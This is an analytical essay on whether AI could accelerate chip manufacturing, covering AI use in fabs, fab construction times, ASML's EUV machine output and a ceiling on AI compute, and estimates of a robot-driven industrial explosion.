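According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, processing wafers individually means that some machines handle fewer wafers an hour, the equipment costs more, and production could take longer. Rapidus does not plan mass production until 2027, and it has not yet shown that its fab can reach a high yield quickly.

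A company could accept lower output in a fab that it used only for research. This may be worthwhile for a leader with plenty of money, because lessons from a small, fast fab would improve the yield in its large ones. AI would make such a fab more attractive by turning the results of one run into a plan for the next within hours.

### What AI has done in working fabs

Chipmakers already use AI for much of the analysis. TSMC uses it to look for defects, detect failing equipment, control processes, analyse yields and estimate measurements that it hasn't taken. Samsung describes a digital copy of an entire fab, and agents that respond to equipment alarms, correct process errors and recommend how to investigate a drop in yield. The published figures cover only a few of these uses.

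| Company | Use | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Mask computation | 20–50% better cost-effectiveness or turnaround | Ordinary processors |
| TSMC | Simulating the chemistry of materials | 50 times as fast on average | Not stated |
| Samsung | Mask correction | 20-fold improvement in early tests | Not stated |
| Intel | Monitoring water, gas and cooling systems | Problems found 30% faster | Intel's earlier methods |
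| Lam Research | Choosing settings for one etch step | $52,000 instead of $105,000, in simulation | Best engineer working alone |

None of these figures measures yield. Nvidia (2026), which supplied the software and chips for TSMC's applications, also reports much less variation in TSMC's processes and notable productivity gains from better scheduling, but gives no numbers for either.

For mask computation, the gain reported from factory use is much smaller than the one reported from tests. Nvidia (2024) reported that its system had made this work 45 to almost 60 times as fast in tests with TSMC. The 2026 figure of 20 to 50 percent doesn't contradict this, because it measures something else, apparently what TSMC gets for the same total spending, but it is the better guide to what the fab gains. Most of the speed-up in the tests came from using Nvidia's processors instead of ordinary ones,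 and generative AI then doubled the speed of part of the work. Samsung's result, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, also comes from early tests.

Mask computation can still delay a project. Nvidia says that a typical set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, and that the fab must redo the computation after many process changes. Faster computation lets the fab start a run sooner, but the run itself takes just as long.

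Intel's results come from equipment that supports the fab, not from the machines that make the chips. According to the Korean news report *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026), Intel spent eight months using AI agents to monitor its supplies of purified water, gases, chemicals and cooling. When something looks wrong, the agents gather the data, look for similar cases and draft a work order, which an engineer must approve. Technicians' workload fell by 15 to 20 percent, and one case saved about $7.5 million a year. A fault in these supplies can contaminate wafers or stop the line, so finding it sooner probably improves yield a little.

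### Higher yields and faster machines

Yield can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how much an already successful manufacturer can gain by raising it. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel had apparently fixed a problem with its 18A process that left some wafers with far fewer good chips than others. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) later reported a yield of 70 percent for 18A. Starting from 70 percent, even a perfect process would produce only 43 percent more working chips.

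Reducing defects raises yield most for large dies. Cutting defects from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre would give 50 percent more good dies at 800 square millimetres, but only 5 percent more at 100. In practice the gain for AI chips is smaller, because companies can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.

A laggard with low yields could benefit more than the leader. Suppose the leader has a yield of 70 percent, the laggard has 35 percent, and AI helps both reach 90. The leader's output rises by 29 percent while the laggard's rises 2.6-fold, so the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's halves. If only the leader improved, that ratio would rise by 29 percent, about as much as three months of growth in compute.

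Data may be the main advantage that TSMC, the leading manufacturer, has in this research. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and its four largest sites can process more than 13 million wafers a year. The same AI would have fewer examples to learn from at a smaller manufacturer. But TSMC guards its know-how and has registered more than 650,000 trade secrets internally since 2013, so American AI companies can't train on it freely. For AI to use all this knowledge, TSMC would have to give those companies' AI access to it or develop its own AI.

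Improving machines can raise chip output without running into the ceiling on yield. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that ASML has raised the power of its EUV light source from 600 to 1,000 watts in a system that can meet customers' operating requirements. ASML expects each machine to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220. Output would rise by only half, compared with two-thirds for power, presumably because a machine also has to move and align the wafers.

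Spread over four years, this gain is about 11 percent a year, close to the 14 percent annual growth in advanced capacity that the Samsung engineer expects without AGI. Chipmakers would get the full gain only if every EUV machine had the new source and the other equipment in the fab could keep up. heise online's *EUV Lithography* notes that chipmakers could print more wafers in the same cleanroom space, and that ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. If AI helped ASML reach that power a few years earlier, and ASML could fit the new sources to machines already in use, output could rise without new fabs. China would gain nothing directly, because its manufacturers have no EUV machines to upgrade.

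## Building fabs and lithography machines

Higher yields and faster machines get more chips out of existing fabs. Once those fabs are full, chipmakers have to build and equip new ones, which is the slowest part of the chip production loop. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months.

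### From decision to volume output

A chipmaker first chooses a site, negotiates subsidies and applies for permits. Builders pour foundations that protect the machines from vibration, then put up the shell. They build the cleanroom inside the shell, with fans that replace all the air about every three seconds, and connect it to purified water, gases, chemicals and power. Equipment suppliers install hundreds of machines. Engineers then qualify the fab by running test wafers until the chips work reliably, and output rises as yields improve and more machines arrive.

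The times below are rough estimates for a large, advanced fab. The steps overlap, so the total is shorter than their sum.

| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site, subsidies and permits | 3–24 months | Legal and organisational |
| Foundations and shell | 9–15 months | Physical, but faster with night shifts and experienced crews |
| Cleanroom and supplies | 6–12 months | Physical, and dependent on skilled installers |
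| Machine installation | 6–12 months | Physical, plus the queue for machines |
| Qualification | 4–9 months | Physical, since one full run takes about four months |
| Ramp to volume | 6–12 months | Physical and organisational |

According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, more than a year passes between the delivery of a lithography machine and the sale of chips from a new production line, so even a finished fab full of new machines will not add to anyone's compute for some time.

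John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. His averages for the five places below differ by only five months, but the times for TSMC's fabs differ much more.

| Place | Average fab, 1990–2020 | TSMC fab | Construction to volume production |
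|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 months | Tainan, 5 nm | 27 months |
| Japan | 19 months | Kumamoto, 12–28 nm | 32 months |
| China | 23 months | Nanjing, 16 nm | 21 months |
| Europe | 23 months, including the Middle East | Dresden, 12–28 nm | 40 months, planned |
| United States | 24 months | Arizona, 4 nm | 43 months |

Some of these fabs are harder to build than others. The one in Tainan was the first to make 5-nanometre chips. The Kumamoto and Dresden fabs use much older processes, so the 40 months planned for Dresden look especially slow. Averages over long periods also don't show a change in the United States. In the 2010s, American fabs took about 30 months and Chinese ones about 22. More recently, Exyte, a company that builds fabs, put the time at 19 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States.

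Most of the 19-month difference between Exyte's figures for building a fab in Arizona and in Taiwan must come from law and organisation, because concrete hardens equally fast in both places and the machines are the same. Taiwanese builders work around the clock, their crews move from one fab to the next, and local officials know what a fab needs.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, started construction in April 2021 and moved in the first machines in December 2022, but volume production began only in late 2024. In 2023 TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. It already made the same chips in Taiwan, so the manufacturing process was not the problem. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, also complained about permits, saying that the company had to help draw up 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million, because the local authorities had none for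 such a plant.

AI could prepare permit applications, plan the work and guide inexperienced installers, but it can't approve a permit. Governments might save more time by waiving rules, as they do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. With AI's help and fewer rules, building a fab in the United States might take close to the 19 months it takes in Taiwan. Building much faster than that would require AI to speed up the physical work too. Chinese builders are already almost as fast as Taiwanese ones, so removing these delays would mostly help the United States catch up with China.

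### The shortage of cleanrooms and memory

Patel says the tightest limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027 is cleanroom space. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so they had nowhere to put new machines when AI needed far more memory. He doesn't expect new fabs to help much until late 2027 or 2028. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan to get space sooner.

Memory is especially hard to divert from other products. HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary memory, so making one gigabyte of it uses wafer capacity that could have made three or four gigabytes for phones and PCs. SK Hynix and Micron have said the shortage could last until 2028 or even 2030 (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). Memory makers are planning several very large fabs, which will open in phases over the coming years.

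This shortage comes from investment decisions made three years ago, which today's AI cannot undo. A better demand forecast in 2023 would have helped more than faster construction does now.

### How ASML builds an EUV machine

Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit will move from buildings to EUV machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

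The light comes from tiny droplets of tin, which a laser hits three times each. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds this source in San Diego. The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics, including about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the pattern.

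One stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity while the machine scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, then stop and start again on the next area. Each layer must align with the one below to within about three nanometres. Because small errors add up, most movements must be accurate to within less than a nanometre.

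ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer on several planes. Its engineers then put it together and test it again, which takes many months.

More orders don't quickly produce more machines, because thousands of companies supply the parts. ASML's *Strategic report* counts 5,100 suppliers in 2025, and Patel puts the number above ten thousand, probably including the suppliers' own suppliers. ASML can't ship a machine if even one essential part is missing. Each machine needs 18 mirrors, so the 65 machines ASML plans for 2026 need about 1,170, and 110 machines would need almost 2,000. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these mirrors, and training more takes a long time.

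Caution also slows expansion. Each company in the chain doubts that demand for AI will last, so it prepares for somewhat less than its customers want, and the shortfall grows from one supplier to the next. The industry has good reason to be careful after many booms and busts, but caution has also left it short of capacity. At the peak of the Covid boom, van Gerven reports, ASML could meet only about half of demand. In response, ASML prepared an expansion that it could start when needed, which is now under way.

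### How many gigawatts the machines can support

Patel calculated a ceiling on AI chip production in 2030 from the number of EUV machines. A gigawatt of data centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five exposures per memory wafer.

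He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt needs

2,000,000 / (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4 machines

working for a year. Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines and expects ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to around 700, enough for at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

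OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week in 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, about a quarter of this ceiling, and Patel thinks it is realistic. The Europe 2031 forecast's estimate of 780 to 870 gigawatts from a similar number of machines is roughly consistent with Patel's, because it adds up several years of production.

The result depends heavily on the speed of the machines and on how much of their time goes to AI. The table uses 700 machines and doesn't round the number per gigawatt, so the first figure is slightly above 200.

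| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt | All machines serve AI | Half serve AI | A quarter serve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | 207 GW a year | 103 | 52 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 276 | 138 | 69 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 414 | 207 | 103 |
| 230 | 1.1 | 635 | 317 | 159 |

The last row uses ASML's rated speed for its current model, 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the model before it. Patel doesn't explain why he assumes only a third of that, though he says he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. Rated speeds assume a fairly low dose of light, and fine patterns often need more. Fabs also lose time between batches and still use older machines. The true average is probably between 75 and 230 wafers an hour, so his ceiling for a fleet working only on AI is likely too low.

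Other simplifications make the ceiling too high. Machines that ASML ships late in 2030 won't print any chips that year. Newer processes also tend to need more EUV exposures per wafer. Some of the capacity will still go to phones, PCs and ordinary servers, even if AI companies can pay more for it.

The calculation measures power rather than computing speed, so if a later chip does twice as much work per watt, 200 gigawatts of those chips provide twice as much compute.

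Money is not the main obstacle to producing more EUV machines. The three and a half machines needed for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for EUV machines with little effect on their total costs, and they would have good reason to do so if higher prices could quickly produce more machines.

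### ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028

ASML has since announced a faster expansion than Patel expected. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, would raise that by 30 percent for 2027, and was looking into a further 30 percent increase for 2028. Low-NA machines are the standard type of EUV machine, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can use. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts the plan at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would take until the end of the decade to get a little above 100.

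These figures are for whole years. Some published accounts overstate ASML's output fourfold by giving yearly figures as quarterly. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* confirms the scale, reporting that ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025.

Much of the increase comes from building machines faster. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML used to take about 22 weeks from starting work on a machine in its cleanrooms to shipping it, and now aims for 15 to 16. It is cutting back on tests, working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks, and converting research cleanroom space to production.

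If the number of machines under construction at any time stays the same, cutting construction time from 22 weeks to 15.5 raises output by about 42 percent. This is more than enough for the 30 percent increase in 2027, but two 30 percent increases multiply output by 1.69, so ASML also needs the additional space. These gains help explain why ASML expects to reach its targets without new cleanrooms, according to the transcript of its July investor call in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

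The plan initially calmed fears of a bottleneck. In July, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that the plan took account of Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas, but that customers had already booked nearly all of the EUV capacity for 2027. The fears returned three months later, when ASML warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales*, 2026). ASML is now looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent increase, and some customers are asking to order machines for 2029 and 2030 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

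Because EUV machines last for many years, even a large increase in annual output changes the total number installed slowly. The following table starts from the upper end of Patel's estimate of that number. It leaves out retirements and the newer high-NA machines, of which ASML still sells very few.

| Year | Low-NA machines made | Total at end of year | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 300 | – |
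| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

If ASML then made 110 machines a year, there would be 780 at the end of 2030. On Patel's assumptions, they could support about 220 gigawatts a year instead of 200. If output instead kept growing by 30 percent a year, there would be about 890 machines, enough for about 250 gigawatts a year. Both capacity figures are only moderately above his ceiling, although ASML would reach 110 machines a year well before he expected.

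### Where faster growth in AI compute has come from

Sales of AI computing power have grown far faster than the number of EUV machines because chips have improved, the machines have become faster, and wafers have shifted from phones and PCs to AI.

A rough calculation separates these effects. If compute per unit of silicon area grows 1.35-fold a year, as Romeo Dean assumed, then 2.5-fold annual growth in total compute requires 1.85 times as much area each year. The EUV fleet grows about 1.23-fold a year. If each machine also becomes 11 percent faster, in line with ASML's target for its newest models, the area that the fleet can print grows 1.37-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.36 probably comes mostly from AI's growing share of wafers.

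AI's share of EUV capacity can't exceed 100 percent. If the share is now a quarter, growth of 1.36-fold a year would bring it to that limit in about four and a half years. If it is already half, it would reach the limit in a little over two years.

Patel's figures suggest that AI chips could still take some capacity from phones and PCs, although he thinks there is already almost none left to take. He expects about 20 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in the United States in 2026. Even if all of it used Rubin chips, printing them would take about 70 machines, or roughly a quarter of the fleet. Data centres elsewhere would raise that share, but probably not close to the whole fleet.

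Both claims could be true, because chipmakers can't move production freely between processes. Patel's firm expects Nvidia alone to have about 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. The shift is therefore nearly over on the process that AI chips use most, while many EUV machines are still used for memory or for chips on other processes. Chipmakers can keep cutting production of memory for consumer devices, but this would reduce sales of those devices. Patel projects that smartphone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 million or 600 million in 2027, with cheap models affected most.

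Once the shift ends, growth depends on the number of machines, their speed and the quality of the chips. At the rates above, AI compute sold would grow about 1.84-fold a year, doubling every 14 months instead of every nine. Without the increase in machine speed, it would grow 1.66-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold growth that Dean's forecast implies for the years after 2027.

A slowdown like this would affect the leader first, because its chipmakers depend on EUV and Chinese chipmakers have to work without it. If Nvidia's output grew 1.84-fold a year and Huawei's continued to grow 2.5-fold, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would fall by about a quarter each year. Huawei would need enough machines of its own to sustain that growth, but a shortage at ASML would not widen the American lead.

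### What AI could speed up

If AI helped ASML and all its suppliers double their planned output from the start of 2027, there would be 535 EUV machines by the end of that year instead of 450, an increase of 19 percent. A year later there would be 755 instead of 560, or 35 percent more. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, even the larger increase equals only about four months of growth, and chips from the new lines would take another year to go on sale.

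Doubling output that quickly would mean ASML making 220 machines in 2028, enough to change the Samsung engineer's mind about AGI. The planned cut in build time shows that ASML had slack to remove, and AI could probably find more by comparing test results and identifying checks that never find a fault. But AI can't shorten the build below the time the remaining physical work takes, and finishing machines faster wouldn't increase the number of mirrors Zeiss can deliver.

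AI could help suppliers less directly by teaching new technicians, inspecting mirrors and planning the movement of parts between thousands of companies. A supplier would still have to buy equipment and hire people before it knew whether demand would last. Long-term contracts can reduce that risk, and customers have begun to make down payments on ASML's machines. Better AI may help most by generating enough revenue to make such commitments credible.

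Faster exposure is the most promising route in the short term because it improves machines that chipmakers already own. In a video interview published by ASML (2026), its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that many upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install, so customers benefit at once. A 10 percent increase in speed across the fleet at the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as about 36 more machines, which is more than half a year's production. AI can also do this kind of upgrade work on a computer, though engineers have to test the results on real machines.

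In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, and the two plan to use AI in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML hopes to develop faster machines and bring them to market sooner, but has reported no measured gain so far.

An AI leader with unlimited money might try to build everything itself. Musk wants Terafab to process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. If they were all 3-nanometre logic wafers, they would need 240 million EUV exposures a year. That would take about 400 machines at Patel's assumed speed, more than exist in the world, and about 130 even at the rated 230 wafers an hour. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts he could quickly develop a manufacturing process for it. Until ASML makes many more machines, a project of this size would mostly take machines from other companies on the leading side.

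### Printing chips in other ways

High-NA machines use wider-angle optics to print in one exposure what standard machines print in several. Intel has begun to use one for some of its most advanced processors, which ASML presents as proof that the technology is mature enough for production. TSMC has called the machines too expensive. ASML expects that as high-NA machines mature, they will become cheaper to use than repeated exposures, and AI could help by finding the causes of faults sooner. But both kinds of machine need Zeiss mirrors and ASML's assembly workers, so making more high-NA machines could reduce the supply of standard ones.

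Patel thinks chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines with DUV machines if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects those chips to perform much worse. Each older chip does less work, so more data has to move between chips, which is far slower than moving it within one. He compares two generations of Nvidia chips made on closely related processes, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. When both run the same large models at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, Blackwell does about 20 times as much work as Hopper, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

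Patel uses this to warn against judging old processes by arithmetic speed alone. It also shows how much designers can gain without a finer process, so a new 7-nanometre chip could be much better than Nvidia's A100 from 2020. AI could speed up the design of such a chip, and the fabs already exist. ASML's supply of the best DUV machines is also limited, at about 130 in 2026.

Memory makers hope to stack memory cells in many layers around the end of the decade, an approach called 3D DRAM. Each EUV exposure would then produce many more bits. Memory accounts for roughly 0.8 million of the 2 million exposures in Patel's estimate for a gigawatt, so halving that number would free about a fifth of the EUV machines. But memory makers would first have to replace much of the other equipment in their fabs.

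Some Western and Japanese companies are trying to avoid parts of ASML's technology. The American start-up xLight wants to use a particle accelerator to supply EUV light to several of ASML's machines at once. Substrate, also American, is developing its own machines, which print with X-rays. Canon of Japan already sells a machine that presses the pattern into the coating like a stamp, but the method has so far struggled to match EUV's alignment accuracy and low defect rate.

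Patel thinks accelerators could eventually disrupt the industry, but they are huge and complicated too. He thinks a method that is both simple and easy to scale is very unlikely to appear by 2030. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to bring it into mass production. At that pace, a new method that first worked in 2027 would reach mass production between 2032 and 2034. AI might shorten the wait by reducing failed prototypes, but the machines would still have to run for long periods in real fabs before a chipmaker trusted them with its main products.

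## Robots that build factories and more robots

People still do most of the physical work of building fabs, power plants and lithography machines. In the full chip production loop, robots would do this work and also build more robots, which would do the same. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this an industrial explosion.

More robots could raise chip production directly, by building and equipping fabs. They could also expand the industries that supply fabs with inputs such as concrete, electricity and parts for EUV machines. Labour has always limited how fast factories can multiply, because a country that doubled its machine tools would soon run out of people to operate them.

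### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI making human workers more productive. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could monitor their work and advise each of them as they went. AI would also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these changes could raise output about tenfold.

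| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | People move to physical work after AI takes over office jobs |
| Total | About 10-fold | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

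This gain happens only once, and chipmaking would probably get much less of it. TSMC is already the best-run firm in its field, and a fab's output depends more on its machines than on how hard people work. Construction could benefit more, especially where skilled workers are scarce.

In the next stage, robots take over the physical work as well. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on. The network as a whole would reproduce, rather than any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits the human body.

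The last stage relies on nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build almost any structure. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as a limit on how fast robot populations could double. The animal comparison shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but it gives little evidence of when engineers could build such machines or whether the machines could make chips.

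### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

One estimate compares the value of factories with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, which is a slip.) If all that value went into new factories, matching the existing ones would take

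5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to between six months and a year. New factories could also start producing before the doubling was complete. With continuous reinvestment and no wear, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years even without better management.

The estimate depends on the cost of robots. Labour accounts for very roughly half of production costs. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only about $1.3 trillion would be left to reinvest, and doubling would take about four years by the simple method. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than workers and to run factories day and night, which would more than make up for this.

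Their other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock might put in three times the hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

That is too optimistic, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories just as often, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. After accounting for this, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then lower this to about a year or less, because AI would replace the expensive human planning and engineering involved in making robots.

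Both estimates assume robots that can do everything a manual worker can. Davidson and Hadshar also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. They conclude, more cautiously than the headline figure suggests, that the first doublings would probably take a few years rather than months or decades.

### Damon Binder's input-output calculation

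Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since replaced these rules of thumb with detailed industrial data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using that year's production methods could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

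He assumes that AGI exists and that it can control machines well enough to do all the physical work of production. Otherwise, technology stays the same. The economist John von Neumann, better known as a mathematician, worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. In simplified form, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the part of that output that industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment. Bx is the total stock of buildings and machines that the industries need, and g is the rate at which it grows. Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible.

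Suppose there were only one industry, and each dollar of its annual output used up 60 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment. That leaves 35 cents for expansion. If producing a dollar a year takes 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, the industry can grow by 0.35 / 0.60, or 58 percent a year, and double in 1.2 years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume most of what it makes and there would be no workers to run extra factories.

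Binder adds obstacles one at a time in a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The doubling times below follow from his growth rates.

| Obstacles included so far | Factories run at present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel get more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
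| New equipment takes a month to start work, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In Binder's estimate, robots add little to the doubling time because they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that works nonstop for a year in place of people earning $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth significantly, but his technical series shows a larger effect. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the doubling time with factories running around the clock would rise from 11 months to 18.

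The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about self-reproducing machines, finding that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. There is more dispute about whether and when full automation will happen. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

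### Electricity takes about four years to double

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Construction would make up about 20 percent of its output, up from 5 percent today, and machinery 17 percent, up from 1 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the American economy could shift to this mix without reducing anyone's present consumption.

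One estimate uses the output of electricity and other utilities to measure the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. That output would take 4.1 to 4.3 years to double the first time, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the industries that make it are small. Running every factory around the clock would cut the time to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back to about four. The next doubling would take only about two years, because by then the economy would make far more machinery.

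Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts would save at most a few months. Most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

A head start gives a smaller advantage while growth is still slow. Binder points out that once output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. During the first four years, the same lead gives less than a twofold advantage in electricity, because even the leader has not yet doubled its supply.

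Still, electricity would probably not be the constraint on AI chips. American power plants generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so doubling their output in four years would add about 125 gigawatts a year. That is roughly six times the data centre capacity that Dylan Patel expects the United States to add in 2026, though robots and factories would also draw on that power.

### Chips could grow more slowly than the average

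A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling the economy. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more capacity. But he had not investigated the question in detail, and acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

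He has a good case on lead times. If an economy could grow at a rate g₀ without delays, and every building and machine took L years to become useful, its growth rate g would satisfy

g × e^(gL) = g₀

If g₀ is 0.79, his figure for factories running around the clock, a two-year delay for everything reduces g to about 0.37, and output would still double in just under two years. Long waits alone would not prevent rapid growth in chipmaking, as long as robots could do all the work.

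A more serious problem is that Binder's model hides bottlenecks. Input-output tables measure purchases in dollars and average over many products, so a machine that only one company can make can't be distinguished from other machinery of the same price. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy using American methods from 2017. No American factory assembles complete EUV machines, and in 2017 chipmakers were not yet mass-producing chips with them. His model shows how fast typical machinery could multiply, but contains almost no information about EUV machines.

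If ASML carries out its plans, there will be about 560 standard EUV machines at the end of 2028. To double that number in a year, ASML would have to make another 560, five times its planned output for 2028, and Zeiss would have to supply about 10,000 mirrors. Doubling it again the next year would take 1,120 more machines. An economy that doubled every year would be 16 times as large after four years, but a fleet of EUV machines growing 24 percent a year would be only 2.4 times as large.

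The economists Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest in this way. Binder argues that if one task in 20 could not be automated, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works for tasks people can learn quickly, but it would help much less with making mirrors for EUV machines, because former office workers could not soon replace the few specialists who have that skill.

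A better reason for optimism is that the companies making chip equipment are small compared with the demand for chips. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched 25 years of research and capital spending by the five largest equipment companies combined. An automated economy could afford to build many copies of their factories at once. How quickly that produced more machines would depend on how soon AI and robots learned the specialists' skills.

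If the robots learned these tasks fast enough, the number of EUV machines could double every year. With machines also becoming 11 percent faster and chips 1.35 times as efficient each year, the AI compute sold would then grow about 3-fold a year (2 × 1.11 × 1.35). At ASML's planned pace, it would grow about 1.84-fold a year once AI chips could take no more capacity from other products. Each year in which only the leader had such robots would therefore multiply the compute ratio by about 1.6 (3 / 1.84).

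Robots could also multiply for years without many more advanced chips. Binder's series uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, half the peak speed of an H100. At that rate, 20 million robots working continuously would need 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what Nvidia is selling in 2026. The estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but if it is roughly right, a country could have an industrial explosion while its supply of new AI chips grew only modestly.

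### What people still do in a fab

The Samsung engineer who expects little acceleration from AGI also thinks humanoid robots would hardly change his forecast. Purpose-built machines already move and process the wafers in an advanced fab, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before relying on it. He suggests that even perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1 percent to production through less scrap and better yield.

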